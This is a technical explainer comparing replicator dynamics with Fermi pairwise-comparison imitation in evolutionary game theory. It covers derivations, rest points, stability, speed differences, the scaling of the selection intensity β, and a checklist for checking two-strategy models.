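# Replicator Dynamics and Fermi Pairwise-Comparison Updating: When They Agree and When They Differ

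## The two rules and the terms used to compare them

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread through a population when the payoff to each behaviour depends on what others do. John Maynard Smith and George Price proposed it in the 1970s. It differs from classical game theory mainly in that players don't have to work out a best move. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2009) describes two ways to interpret the process: organisms that do well leave more offspring, or people imitate others who are doing well.

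An evolutionary game model needs a game, which sets the payoffs, and an update rule, which sets how people change strategy. The replicator equation and the Fermi rule are two standard update rules. In some games, the choice between them affects only how fast the population changes. In others, it can affect the population's long-run behaviour. Games with two strategies are enough to introduce the terms needed to tell these cases apart.

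### Payoffs and population states

Two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Each can get out and shovel (cooperate) or stay in the car and hope that the other one does it (defect). A payoff matrix lists what a player earns for each combination of choices, with one row for each strategy of the player's own and one column for each strategy of the opponent. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, use these numbers for the snowdrift game, which biologists also know as Hawk-Dove:

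| Your strategy | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| Defect | 5 | 0 |

Swapping the 1 and the 0 turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting now earns more whatever the other player does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects), although both players would be better off if both cooperated than if both defected.

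When a large population plays the game instead of two drivers, the population state is the list of shares x_i of people who use each strategy i. The shares add up to 1, so with two strategies the share of cooperators, x, is enough to describe the state. The population is well-mixed if everyone is equally likely to meet, and to copy, anyone else. In that case a person's average payoff depends only on their own strategy and on x. In the snowdrift game, cooperators average 3x + 1(1 − x) = 1 + 2x, and defectors average 5x.

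If 20% of people cooperate, cooperators earn 1.4 on average and defectors earn 1.0. The payoff gap Δπ is the average payoff of one strategy minus that of another in the current state, so here it is 0.4 in favour of cooperating. The average payoff over the whole population is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.08. This assumes that people play often enough between changes of strategy for their earnings to settle near these averages.

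### Equilibrium, rest points and stability

A population state is a Nash equilibrium if nobody could earn more by being the only one to switch. Every strategy in use must therefore earn at least as much as every other strategy, including unused ones. In the snowdrift game the two average payoffs are equal when 1 + 2x = 5x, so x = 1/3 is a Nash equilibrium, with everyone earning 5/3. A population of all cooperators is not at equilibrium, because a single defector would earn 5 instead of 3. A population of all defectors is not at equilibrium either, because a single cooperator would earn 1 instead of 0.

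A Nash equilibrium depends only on a game's payoffs. A rest point is a state that the dynamics leave unchanged, so it depends on the update rule as well as the game. Much of the trouble in comparing rules comes from treating the two concepts as the same.

A rest point is stable if the population returns to it after a small disturbance. Mathematicians call this "asymptotically stable" and often use "stable" for the weaker property that the population stays nearby without necessarily returning. In the snowdrift game, the state x = 1/3 is stable under the replicator equation. When cooperators make up less than a third of the population, they earn more than defectors and their share rises; when they make up more than a third, their share falls.

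A Nash equilibrium can be unstable. Roca and colleagues give an example in the stag hunt, a game in which the best choice is to do what the other player does. Cooperating earns 6 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while defecting earns 5 against a cooperator and 2 against a defector. The two strategies do equally well when half the population cooperates (x = 1/2), which is a Nash equilibrium and also a rest point of the replicator equation. But at 51% cooperators, cooperating earns 3.55 and defecting 3.53, and this small advantage is enough to move the population to full cooperation. At 49% the advantage reverses and everyone ends up defecting.

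### The replicator equation

Under the replicator equation, each strategy's share grows at a per-head rate equal to its own payoff minus the population's average payoff. In symbols,

dx_i/dt = x_i (π_i − π_avg),

where π_i is the average payoff of strategy i and π_avg is the average over everybody. In the snowdrift game with 20% cooperators, the per-head growth rate of cooperation is 1.4 − 1.08 = 0.32, so the share of cooperators is rising at 0.2 × 0.32 = 0.064 per unit of time. With two strategies the equation reduces to dx/dt = x(1 − x)Δπ, where Δπ is the payoff of the strategy with share x minus that of the other. A strategy with no users has x_i = 0 and so never appears, however well it would do.

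The replicator equation came out of biology. In 1973 Maynard Smith and Price defined an evolutionarily stable strategy as one that, once everybody uses it, resists invasion by a small group of mutants. Their definition did not describe how the population changes over time, which Taylor and Jonker (1978) did. Their main theorem is that, leaving aside degenerate cases, an evolutionarily stable state is always stable when change is continuous. They also found that this can fail when change comes in discrete steps, because the population may overshoot. Sandholm (2015), in *Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics*, traces the equation's name to a 1983 paper by Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund. According to the encyclopedia article *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2009), they were following Richard Dawkins.

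In the original interpretation of the replicator equation, payoff is reproductive success, and organisms don't compare themselves with one another. Economists later reinterpreted the equation as the overall result of people imitating one another. This interpretation makes it natural to compare the equation with the Fermi rule.

Roca and colleagues list four assumptions behind the replicator equation: the population is infinitely large, people meet at random or play against everyone, there is no mutation, and the rate of change is linear in payoff differences. They call this linearity the core of the definition. A modeller can impose the other three assumptions on the Fermi rule too, so the real difference between the two rules is linearity.

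### The Fermi rule

The Fermi rule describes one person at one moment. Pick someone at random, and then pick a second person for them to look at. The first person adopts the strategy of the second with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−βΔπ)),

where Δπ is the second person's payoff minus the first person's own. The number β, the selection intensity, sets how strongly payoffs steer the decision. Take the snowdrift population with 20% cooperators again, and let β = 1. A defector who looks at a cooperator sees a gap of 0.4 and switches with probability 0.60. A cooperator who looks at a defector sees a gap of −0.4 and switches with probability 0.40. People do therefore copy strategies that are doing worse than their own, only less often, and when payoffs are equal the decision is a coin toss.

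The formula is the Fermi function of statistical physics, with payoffs in place of energies and 1/β in place of temperature. Physicists had long used this function to model switching between two states, as in Roy Glauber's 1963 scheme, where it gives the probability that a spin (a tiny magnet in a model of a magnetic material) reverses direction.

Two lines of work brought such formulas into game theory. In 1993 the economist Lawrence Blume used an exponential rule, now known as the logit or log-linear rule, in which a person compares all the available strategies and need not look at anyone else. In 1998 Szabó and Tőke applied the formula to imitation in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*. Their players sat on a grid, played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours and with themselves, and then considered copying one random neighbour. Szabó and Tőke introduced a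 noise parameter K, the counterpart of 1/β, "to permit irrational choices". They chose this rule partly because it suited the approximation method they wanted to use alongside their simulations. They also noted that the rule cannot create a new strategy, so nothing changes once everyone on the grid cooperates or everyone defects.

On a grid, people copy only their neighbours, so the population is not well-mixed. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006), in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation*, moved the rule to a well-mixed population of finite size and named the process "pairwise comparison". They wanted a single model that ranged from pure chance, at β = 0, to the extreme in which the person with the higher payoff always replaces the one with the lower payoff. This is the version of the Fermi rule compared with the replicator equation.

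### Putting the rules on the same footing

Replicator dynamics began as a deterministic equation for the shares of strategies in an infinite population, while Fermi updating began as a rule for individuals that produces a different history each time it runs in a finite population.

Comparing a simulation of the Fermi rule directly with the replicator equation can mislead, because the simulated population is finite and the equation assumes an infinite one. Suppose that a simulation of 50 people playing the snowdrift game under the Fermi rule ends with everybody defecting, while the replicator equation predicts that a third of people will go on cooperating. The discrepancy comes from the finite population, not the Fermi formula. Traulsen and colleagues show that any finite population without mutation must end up with a single strategy, though this can take an enormously long time. The same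 would happen to 50 people who followed an imitation rule built to match the replicator equation.

The two rules can be compared fairly in two ways. One is to let the population under the Fermi rule grow without limit until chance averages out, which gives the Fermi equation, and then compare the two equations. The other is to find an individual rule that leads to the replicator equation, such as the linear imitation rule, and compare the two individual rules in populations of the same size. Sandholm gives the general result that links individual rules to equations. Over any fixed stretch of time, the probability that a population stays arbitrarily close to the path given by its equation approaches one as the population grows. The result does not cover unlimited time, so questions about the very long run need separate treatment.

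### Two meanings of "pairwise comparison"

Anyone searching the literature for results on the Fermi rule will find "pairwise comparison" used in different senses. In physics and biology, it normally means that one person compares payoffs with another and may copy them, as in the work of Traulsen and colleagues. *Universality of weak selection* (2010) widens the term to cover any imitation probability that depends on the payoff gap, including the Fermi rule. Economists often use the term differently. In Sandholm's classification, pairwise comparison dynamics are a family in which a person compares two strategies and need not involve a second person.

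Updating rules can be imitative or direct. Under an imitative rule, a person finds a candidate strategy by looking at somebody who uses it, so common strategies come up often and absent ones never do. Under a direct rule, the person draws the candidate from all possible strategies, whether or not anybody uses it. Szabó and Fáth's 2007 review, *Evolutionary games on graphs*, calls the two kinds non-innovative and innovative. The replicator equation and the Fermi rule are both imitative.

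The best-known direct pairwise-comparison rule gives the Smith dynamic, which comes from M. J. Smith's work on how drivers choose routes through a road network. A person draws a strategy from the list and, if it has a higher payoff than their current one, switches at a rate proportional to the difference. Otherwise they keep their current strategy. If the person instead draws a fellow player and considers that player's strategy, the same switching rule gives the replicator equation.

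This one change is enough to alter the rest points. Stella and Bauso (2021), in *The Impact of Irrational Behaviours in the Optional Prisoner's Dilemma*, work through the prisoner's dilemma given above, with payoffs of 3 and 0 for cooperating and 5 and 1 for defecting. The payoff gap between cooperating and defecting is −(1 + x), and the two equations for the share of cooperators are

replicator: dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x)

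Smith ("pairwise comparison" in their paper): dx/dt = −x(1 + x).

The replicator equation and the direct rule both have a stable rest point at x = 0, where everybody defects. Of the two, only the replicator equation also has a rest point at x = 1, where everybody cooperates. An imitator there has no defector to copy, so nothing changes, even though a lone defector would earn 5 instead of 3. Under the direct rule, people choose from a list of strategies that includes defection, so cooperation collapses at once. The Fermi rule also has a rest point at x = 1, because it too works by imitation.

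Sandholm notes that an imitative population cannot settle at this kind of extra rest point if every strategy has some users at the start. However, the population changes more slowly near the rest point. With 99% cooperators, the share of cooperators falls at a rate of about 0.02 under the replicator equation and 1.97 under the Smith dynamic, a factor of 100. At 50% cooperators, the factor is only 2.

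The more serious risk is carrying over theorems because the rules share the name "pairwise comparison". Under the economists' pairwise comparison dynamics, the rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria in every game. This result doesn't hold for the Fermi rule, which can also rest at states where a better strategy has no users. Errors can arise at other states too. In standard rock-paper-scissors, Sandholm's phase diagrams show the population moving in closed loops under the replicator equation but converging to equal shares of the three strategies under the Smith dynamic.

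A paper's formula shows which meaning applies, but its wording may not, since Sandholm also lists "imitation via pairwise comparisons" among the imitative rules. The rule is imitative if the rate of switching to a strategy includes that strategy's current share as a factor, or if the text describes a person choosing a neighbour or a role model. For example, *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) uses "pairwise-comparison updating" for a procedure in which a random individual picks a random neighbour and imitates them with the Fermi probability. This is the Fermi rule on a network, and under it nobody can adopt a strategy that has died out.

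## Deriving both equations and checking a two-strategy game

The replicator equation and the Fermi equation can both come from a process in which one person repeatedly looks at another and may copy their strategy. Counting how many people switch in each direction gives both equations and shows where they differ.

The worked numbers come from a game with two strategies. Strategy A always earns 1. Strategy B earns 4 against someone using A and 0 against someone using B. If x is the share of people using A, then B earns 4x on average, and the payoff gap in favour of A is Δπ = 1 − 4x. The two strategies earn the same at x = 0.25. A does better below that share and B does better above it, so the population settles into a mixture, as in the snowdrift game.

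### Counting the people who switch

At each event, we draw one person at random from a large population, then a second person as their role model. The first person uses B with probability 1 − x and the role model uses A with probability x, so the chance of drawing a B-user with an A-user as role model is x(1 − x). The chance of drawing an A-user with a B-user as role model is the same. If both use the same strategy, nothing changes.

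Let g be the probability of copying, which depends on the role model's payoff minus one's own. A B-user who looks at an A-user sees a gap of Δπ, and an A-user who looks at a B-user sees −Δπ. People therefore join A at the rate x(1 − x)g(Δπ) and leave it at the rate x(1 − x)g(−Δπ). If one unit of time contains as many events as there are people, the share of A changes at a rate equal to inflow minus outflow:

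dx/dt = x(1 − x)[g(Δπ) − g(−Δπ)].

The factor x(1 − x) comes from who meets whom, so it is the same for every rule of this kind, and the choice of rule affects only the term in brackets.

In a finite population the share also fluctuates around this path, because each event is random. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, expand the probabilities of single switches for a large population of N people. They get the equation above plus a noise term that shrinks as 1/√N, so an infinite population follows the equation exactly. In their simulations of a prisoner's dilemma that started with 10% defectors, the average distance from the equation across a million runs fell in proportion to 1/N.

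### The linear rule gives the replicator equation

The copying rule in that 2005 paper, which its authors call "local update", is

g(Δπ) = 1/2 + (w/2)(Δπ/Δπ_max).

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection, and Δπ_max is the largest gap the game allows, which keeps the probability between 0 and 1. When one subtracts g(−Δπ) from g(Δπ), the halves cancel and the gap terms add up:

dx/dt = (w/Δπ_max) x(1 − x)Δπ.

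This is the replicator equation multiplied by a constant. The largest gap in the running game is 3, so with w = 1 the population passes through the same states as under the replicator equation, at a third of the speed.

A one-sided rule gives the same equation. In *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, Fontanari (2024) lets people copy only someone who is doing better, with probability equal to the payoff gap divided by its maximum. People therefore switch only to A when A is ahead and only away from A when it is behind. In both cases, the probability of switching to A minus the probability of switching away is Δπ/Δπ_max. Under local update, people sometimes copy a worse strategy, which never happens under Fontanari's rule. This doesn't change the equation in an infinite population, because only the net flow matters.

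The replicator equation can arise even when people don't compare payoffs. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, list a rule in which the chance of copying a role model rises with the role model's payoff and doesn't depend on the copier's own. The inflow to A is then proportional to K + π_A and the outflow to K + π_B, where K is a constant that keeps both positive. Subtracting the outflow from the inflow cancels K and gives the replicator equation again. So a population's fit to the replicator equation is, by itself, poor evidence about how individuals decide.

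With more than two strategies, a person who uses strategy i can gain or lose followers in encounters with users of every other strategy j, so the flows add up:

dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j [g(π_i − π_j) − g(π_j − π_i)].

For the linear rule, the bracket is proportional to π_i − π_j. Averaging this difference over the population gives π_i − π_avg, the growth term in the general replicator equation. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* carries out this step for local update with any number of strategies.

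### The Fermi rule gives a curve that levels off

Under the Fermi rule, the bracket is

1/(1 + exp(−βΔπ)) − 1/(1 + exp(βΔπ)).

Multiply the top and bottom of the first fraction by exp(βΔπ/2), and those of the second by exp(−βΔπ/2). Both fractions then have the denominator exp(βΔπ/2) + exp(−βΔπ/2), and their difference is the definition of the hyperbolic tangent of βΔπ/2. The Fermi equation is therefore

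dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(βΔπ/2).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. Near 0 it is almost a straight line through the origin with slope 1. The 2006 paper by Traulsen and colleagues that brought the Fermi rule to well-mixed populations also gives this equation.

Hauert and McAvoy (2024) derive the Fermi rule another way in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*. Each person has fitness exp(βπ), where π is their payoff, and copies a role model with probability equal to the role model's fitness divided by the sum of the two fitnesses. Dividing top and bottom by the role model's fitness gives the Fermi formula. The Fermi curve thus reflects an assumption that equal increases in payoff multiply fitness by equal factors.

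The levelling off can be seen in a population of 10,000 playing the running game, with 90% using A and β = 2. B earns 3.6 on average and A earns 1, a gap of 2.6. In one unit of time, about 900 A-users compare payoffs with a B-user, and the Fermi rule makes 99.5% of them switch. About 900 B-users compare payoffs with an A-user, and about 0.5% of them switch. The net loss to A is about 890 people, or 8.9 percentage points of the population. If B earned ten times as much, the loss could rise only to 900, because at most all 900 of those A-users would switch. The replicator equation has no such ceiling, and its speed at this mix grows in proportion to the gap.

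### How close the two equations are when gaps are small

For small values of z, tanh(z) is approximately z − z³/3. Keeping only the first term gives

dx/dt ≈ (β/2) x(1 − x)Δπ,

the replicator equation running at speed β/2. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, who compare several update rules in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, find that the Fermi process recovers the replicator equation only under weak selection, whereas the local update recovers it at any strength as long as there is no mutation.

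The cubic term shows how much the approximation costs. It overstates the speed by a fraction of about (βΔπ)²/12:

| Size of βΔπ | Replicator speed (at β/2) too high by |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1% |
| 1.1 | 10% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 5 | 153% |

The error depends on β and the payoff gap Δπ only through their product, so "weak selection" means that βΔπ is small. A small β may not be enough if the gap is large. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) points out that, under the Fermi rule, multiplying all payoffs by a factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor.

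The same expansion works for any smooth copying rule. When the payoff gap Δπ is small, g(Δπ) − g(−Δπ) is approximately 2g′(0)Δπ, where g′(0) is the slope of the copying probability at equal payoffs. For the Fermi rule this slope is β/4, so the speed is β/2. *Universality of weak selection* mentions a variant by Szabó and Hauert, 1/(1 + exp(−Δπ + α)), in which α shifts the curve sideways. Raising α from 0 to 2 lowers the probability of copying an equally successful role model from 50% to 12%, and the speed near equal payoffs from 0.50 to 0.21.

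### Why two strategies end up in the same place

When βΔπ is large, the Fermi equation isn't close to the replicator equation in speed. With two strategies, it still leads to the same outcome from every starting point. To prove this, write the Fermi equation as

dx/dt = s(x) · x(1 − x)Δπ, where s(x) = tanh(βΔπ/2)/Δπ,

and set s(x) = β/2 in states where the gap is zero. The tanh of a positive number is positive and the tanh of a negative number is negative, so s(x) is positive in every state as long as β is above 0. The Fermi equation is then the replicator equation multiplied by a positive speed that varies from state to state.

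Both equations have the same rest points, because both rates of change are zero only at x = 0, at x = 1 and wherever Δπ = 0. In every other state, both equations move the population in the same direction. With two strategies, the population state is a single number between 0 and 1, so it moves along a line and approaches the next rest point in its direction of travel without crossing it. The two equations therefore agree on which rest points are stable and on the basin of attraction of each one, the set of starting states that lead to it.

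In the running game, every population that starts with both strategies in use approaches x = 0.25, whether β is 0.01 or 100. In the stag hunt, the threshold stays at 50% cooperators for every β above 0. At β = 0, people ignore payoffs and the tanh term is zero for every x, so every state is a rest point.

The argument requires only that a B-user is more likely to copy an A-user with a higher payoff than an A-user is to copy a B-user with a lower payoff. This holds for any g that rises strictly with the payoff gap. *General non-linear imitation leads to limit cycles in eco-evolutionary dynamics* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for two strategies in a fixed environment, where the choice of strictly increasing imitation function does not change the qualitative dynamics. *On imitation dynamics in potential population games* (2017) finds that, for a broad class of imitation rules that includes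 the replicator equation, the only rest points with two actions are the states where everyone uses the same action and any mixed Nash equilibrium in between.

Two other rules show how much the property guarantees. The first lacks it: people flip a coin whenever the payoff gap is smaller than 0.1. Inflow and outflow then balance in every state where the gap is that small, so in the running game every share of A between 22.5% and 27.5% is a rest point, instead of 25% being the only stable one. *Universality of weak selection* considers the rule 1/(1 + exp(−Δπ³)), which uses the cube of the gap. It has the property, so x = 0.25 is still the stable rest point. But the rule's slope at equal payoffs is zero, so no rescaling of time makes it match the replicator equation near that point. Halving the distance to the rest point cuts the speed by a factor of eight, compared with a factor of two under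 the replicator equation.

### Games played in groups

So far the payoff gap has been linear in x, as it always is when people meet in pairs. The proof also holds when the gap is any smooth function of the population state, even one that changes sign several times. Each point where the gap changes sign is a rest point of both equations and has the same stability under both.

Hauert and McAvoy apply both equations to a public goods game, in which each member of a group may contribute to a common pool. A multiplier increases the pool, and all members share the result equally, whether or not they contributed. The multiplier is fixed in the standard version, but Hauert and McAvoy let it rise or fall with the number of contributors, which makes each strategy's average payoff a curve in x. Defectors earn more than cooperators within every mixed group, yet cooperators can earn more on average across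 the population because they are more often in groups with many contributors.

Suppose groups have eight members, contributing costs 1, and the multiplier rises evenly from 2 with one contributor to 8 when everyone contributes. If a fraction x of the population contributes and groups form at random, contributors earn on average 1.5x − 0.75 more than non-contributors. Contributing therefore spreads if more than half the population already contributes and dies out if less than half does. Both the replicator equation and the Fermi equation, at every β above 0, give this threshold. If the multiplier instead falls evenly from 9 to 1 as more people contribute, both equations have a stable mixture with 6.25% contributors.

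### Comparing speeds in the running game

The population can take much longer to reach a stable rest point under one equation than under the other. Near the rest point, a small deviation shrinks at a steady percentage rate, given by the slope of dx/dt. At x = 0.25, x(1 − x) is 0.1875 and the payoff gap falls by 4 per unit of x, so the deviation shrinks at a rate of 0.1875 × 4 = 0.75 under the replicator equation and 0.75β/2 under the Fermi equation.

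With β = 2 the two rates are equal, and either equation halves a small deviation in 0.92 units of time. With β = 0.2 the Fermi equation takes 9.2 units. Choosing β = 2 thus sets the two clocks to the same speed near the rest point, so any difference further away comes from the curve of tanh:

| Share using A | Payoff gap Δπ | dx/dt, replicator | dx/dt, Fermi (β = 2) | Replicator speed ÷ Fermi speed |
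|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.038 | 0.032 | 1.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 0.50 | −1.0 | −0.250 | −0.190 | 1.3 |
| 0.90 | −2.6 | −0.234 | −0.089 | 2.6 |

At x = 0.9, x changes about 2.6 times more slowly under the Fermi equation than under the replicator equation. In a population that starts with 90% A-users, their share falls to 30% after 3.0 units of time under the replicator equation and after 4.3 under the Fermi equation. No single rescaling of time removes this difference, because a factor that matches the speeds at x = 0.9 would make them disagree near x = 0.25. A modeller who fits the replicator equation to early data from a Fermi population would therefore predict a slower finish than actually occurs.

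If the payoff gap Δπ is the same in every state, then so is tanh(βΔπ/2), and the Fermi equation equals the replicator equation multiplied by a constant. The two equations then give the same trajectories at every β, up to a constant change in speed. This happens in the donation game, a form of the prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating has a cost c to the cooperator and gives the other player a larger benefit, because defectors are ahead by c whatever the share of cooperators. A match between the two rules in such a game is little evidence that they match in games where the gap varies.

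### What the proof assumes

Four of the assumptions are easy to overlook in a simulation: the population is infinite, people compare average payoffs, they update one at a time in continuous time, and strategies change only through copying. If payoffs come from a single encounter, Fontanari shows that the linear rule still leads to the replicator equation but that a nonlinear rule such as the Fermi rule does not. If everyone updates at once, the population can overshoot a rest point it would otherwise approach smoothly.

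The requirement that only copying changes strategies matters for the rest points. Under pure copying, inflow and outflow share the factor x(1 − x), so rest points depend only on whether the gap is zero. A second process, such as mutation, has its own speed, so its balance with copying depends on β. Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, adds committed cooperators to a population that plays the prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary players can copy the committed cooperators, who never change strategy.

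Suppose Masuda's equations for the Fermi rule include 10 committed cooperators for every 100 ordinary people. Cooperating earns 1 against a cooperator, defecting earns 1.5 against a cooperator, and both earn 0 against a defector. At β = 0.1, all the ordinary people end up cooperating. At β = 0.5 about 59% of them do, and at β = 2 only about 26%. Without the committed group, everyone would end up defecting at all three values of β. With the committed group, β affects the outcome as well as the speed, so it is no longer true that the rules agree for two strategies.

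The proof also assumes that people meet one role model at random. Mertikopoulos and Viossat study people who meet several others before deciding whom to imitate, which can give rare strategies an advantage. If two strategies always earn the same and the rarer one has this advantage, the population moves towards equal shares. Making one strategy slightly worse shifts the resting point only a little, so a strategy that always earns less can survive. Mertikopoulos and Viossat demonstrate this in two-strategy games for rules that use one payoff rather than comparing two.

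Finally, there must be a single population. Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert compare the replicator equation with the adjusted replicator equation, which divides the rate of change by the population's average fitness. In one population, this changes only the speed at each state, as does replacing the replicator equation with the Fermi equation. In a game between males and females, each sex has its own average fitness, so the adjusted equation divides their rates of change by different numbers. The replicator equation then moves the two populations in closed loops around the mixed equilibrium, while the adjusted equation brings them to it. The proof above relies on a single share moving along one line, and only under that condition is it harmless for the speed to vary between states.

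### Checking a model

The following steps test whether a two-strategy result found under one rule also holds under the other.

1. Write each strategy's average payoff as a function of x and find where the gap is zero. If the gap changes from positive to negative as x rises, that rest point is stable under both rules; if it changes from negative to positive, the point is a threshold. In the running game the only crossing is at 0.25, from positive to negative.
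2. Read the code for anything besides copying a random role model that can change a person's strategy. If there is something, add its inflow and outflow to dx/dt and solve for the rest points again at the values of β of interest.
3. If timing matters, find the largest size of βΔπ among the states the population passes through. Below 0.35, the replicator equation with speed β/2 is within about 1%. In the running game the gap is never larger than 3, so β = 0.1 is safe from any starting point. With β = 2 and a start at 90% A-users, solve the Fermi equation numerically instead.
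4. Check what one unit of time means. Masuda's version draws a pair and lets either person replace the other, so a mixed pair always produces a change in one direction or the other. His equation consequently runs twice as fast as the one derived above.
5. Simulate the individual rule and plot it against the equation for at least two population sizes. With β = 2 and 10,000 people, the share of A in the running game should hover around 25% with a standard deviation of about 0.35 percentage points; with 100 people, the standard deviation is about 3.5 points.

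The online textbook *Agent-Based Evolutionary Game Dynamics* works through the last step in the simulation language NetLogo, solving the equation as the simulation runs and plotting both together. If the gap between them doesn't shrink as the population grows, chance isn't the cause, and the first thing to check is whether the simulation breaks one of the equation's assumptions, such as average payoffs or updating one person at a time.

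## What the selection intensity means and how to set it

The Fermi rule has a parameter, β, that the replicator equation lacks and that anyone using the rule has to choose. In the running game, β affects only how quickly the population reaches its rest point of 25% A-users, but it can change the outcome when there is mutation, a third strategy or a small population. Published values range from 0.01 to more than 5, and comparing them requires knowing how each paper measured payoffs.

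### β as an inverse temperature

Take two people who use different strategies, one of whom earns Δπ more than the other. When the lower earner looks at the higher earner, the probability of copying is p = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔπ)). When the higher earner looks at the lower earner, it is 1 − p. Dividing the first probability by the second gives

p / (1 − p) = exp(βΔπ).

So βΔπ is the natural logarithm of the odds that copying goes towards the better strategy.

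| βΔπ | Odds in favour of the better strategy | Probability that the lower earner copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

Glauber's scheme for magnets has the same structure. A spin reverses with probability 1/(1 + exp(ΔE/T)), where ΔE is the resulting change in energy and T is the temperature in units of energy. A reversal that releases energy E is therefore exp(E/T) times as likely as the opposite reversal, which is the formula for the odds of copying with 1/T in the role of β. Energy differences hardly affect which way the spins point when T is high and almost entirely determine it when T is low, just as payoff gaps have little effect on copying when β is small and almost entirely determine it when β is large.

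The analogy with spins is exact for a single comparison but doesn't extend to the whole population. A spin can reverse even when all the spins point the same way, whereas someone who follows the Fermi rule can't adopt a strategy that nobody else uses, however high the temperature.

### From coin tosses to copying anyone who does better

At β = 0, the player in each comparison copies the other's strategy with probability 1/2, whatever their payoffs. Strategy shares therefore stay constant in an infinite population, but in a finite one they change at random until one strategy has taken over.

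When βΔπ is small, the copying probability is approximately 1/2 + βΔπ/4, and the population follows the replicator equation at β/2 times its usual speed, as derived earlier.

As β goes to infinity, the S-shaped curve sharpens into a step. A person who looks at somebody with a higher payoff always copies them, and a person who looks at somebody with a lower payoff never does. The Fermi equation becomes

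dx/dt = x(1 − x) when A is ahead, and −x(1 − x) when B is ahead.

As the selection intensity goes to infinity, only the sign of the payoff gap matters. In their 2006 paper, Traulsen and colleagues call this limit semi-deterministic, because the direction of each switch is determined but its timing is random.

This limit differs from best response, a rule under which anyone who reconsiders picks the strategy that earns most against the current population. A best responder needs to know the payoffs of all the strategies, including those nobody uses, while an imitator needs only to meet somebody who is doing better. In the running game, if 99.9% of people use A, B earns about 4 and A earns 1, so everybody would gain by switching, but only one person in a thousand is there to copy. At infinite β, the population takes 8.0 units of time to fall to 25% A-users. Under best response it takes 1.4,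 if everyone reconsiders once per unit of time on average. Starting from 100% A-users, best responders still need 1.4 units, but imitators never switch.

With more than two strategies, the two rules can also disagree about the direction of change. At infinite β, a person who earns 1 and meets somebody who earns 2 will copy them, even if a third strategy earns 3.

This confusion appears in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020), which uses the Fermi rule to model whether AI researchers follow ethical guidelines that lower their own payoffs. A footnote states that the rule gives the replicator dynamic when the selection intensity λ equals 1 and the best-response dynamic as λ goes to infinity.

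Both halves of that claim are wrong. An intensity of 1 can't be special, because β is measured per unit of payoff. Restating the same payoffs in cents instead of euros would change β from 1 to 0.01. The replicator equation appears when the product of intensity and payoff gap is small. The same footnote comes close to this condition when it notes that weak selection makes the copying probability linear. Infinite intensity gives the rule "copy anyone who does better".

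In this model, the first half of the footnote is nearly true. Each researcher starts with an endowment of 1, and with randomly formed groups the average payoffs of the two strategies can't differ by more than 1. At λ = 1, the replicator equation at speed 1/2 is therefore at most about 8% too fast. The paper's results don't depend on the footnote, since LaCroix and Mohseni compute them directly from the Fermi formula with λ = 5, where the approximation can be wrong by a factor of 2.5.

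### What sets the scale

Adding a constant to every entry of the payoff matrix changes nothing under the Fermi rule, because the rule uses only differences between payoffs, whereas multiplying every entry by a constant rescales β. Altrock and Traulsen (2008) note the effect of adding a constant in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*.

Adding a constant to all payoffs does change selection under some rules, such as the Moran process, a model from population genetics that Altrock and Traulsen also analyse. Individuals in this process reproduce in proportion to their fitness, which in their version is 1 − β + βπ. If two strategies earn 1 and 2 and β is 0.5, their fitnesses are 1 and 1.5, an advantage of 50%. Add 10 to both payoffs and the fitnesses are 6 and 6.5, an advantage of about 8%. Shifting payoffs upwards to avoid negative numbers therefore weakens selection under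 the Moran process but does not affect it under the Fermi rule.

Papers also differ in whether they add up a player's payoffs over all partners or average them, which changes the scale of β but is less visible in the formulas. In the 2006 paper by Traulsen and colleagues, each of N people plays everybody else and keeps the total. Altrock and Traulsen divide the total by N − 1. A given β with summed payoffs is therefore equivalent to β(N − 1) with averaged ones.

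One game in the 2006 paper is a prisoner's dilemma with 20 players, in which cooperating earns 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while defecting earns 4 and 2. Defecting is better by 1 in every encounter. Over a round of games, a defector's total is 21 higher than a cooperator's, however many players cooperate. (The difference is 21 rather than 19 because a defector has one more cooperator to play against and one fewer defector.) At β = 0.01 the product βΔπ is 0.21, and selection is weak. At β = 0.1 the product is 2.1, and a cooperator who compares payoffs with a defector switches with probability 0.89, so selection is no longer weak even though β looks small.

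Summed payoffs also make it harder to match a simulation to an equation. If β stays at 0.1 while the population grows from 20 to 1,000, the payoff gap in this game grows to 1,001, and β times the gap grows to about 100. The simulation then approaches the step rule instead of the Fermi equation for the average payoffs. To get the tanh curve derived earlier, a modeller has to use average payoffs or scale β as 1/N.

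In the replicator equation, multiplying all payoffs by 10 makes the population pass through the same states ten times as fast, and adding a constant to all of them changes nothing. A paper that uses the equation therefore doesn't need to report a selection intensity, so a modeller who replaces the equation with the Fermi rule has to choose one.

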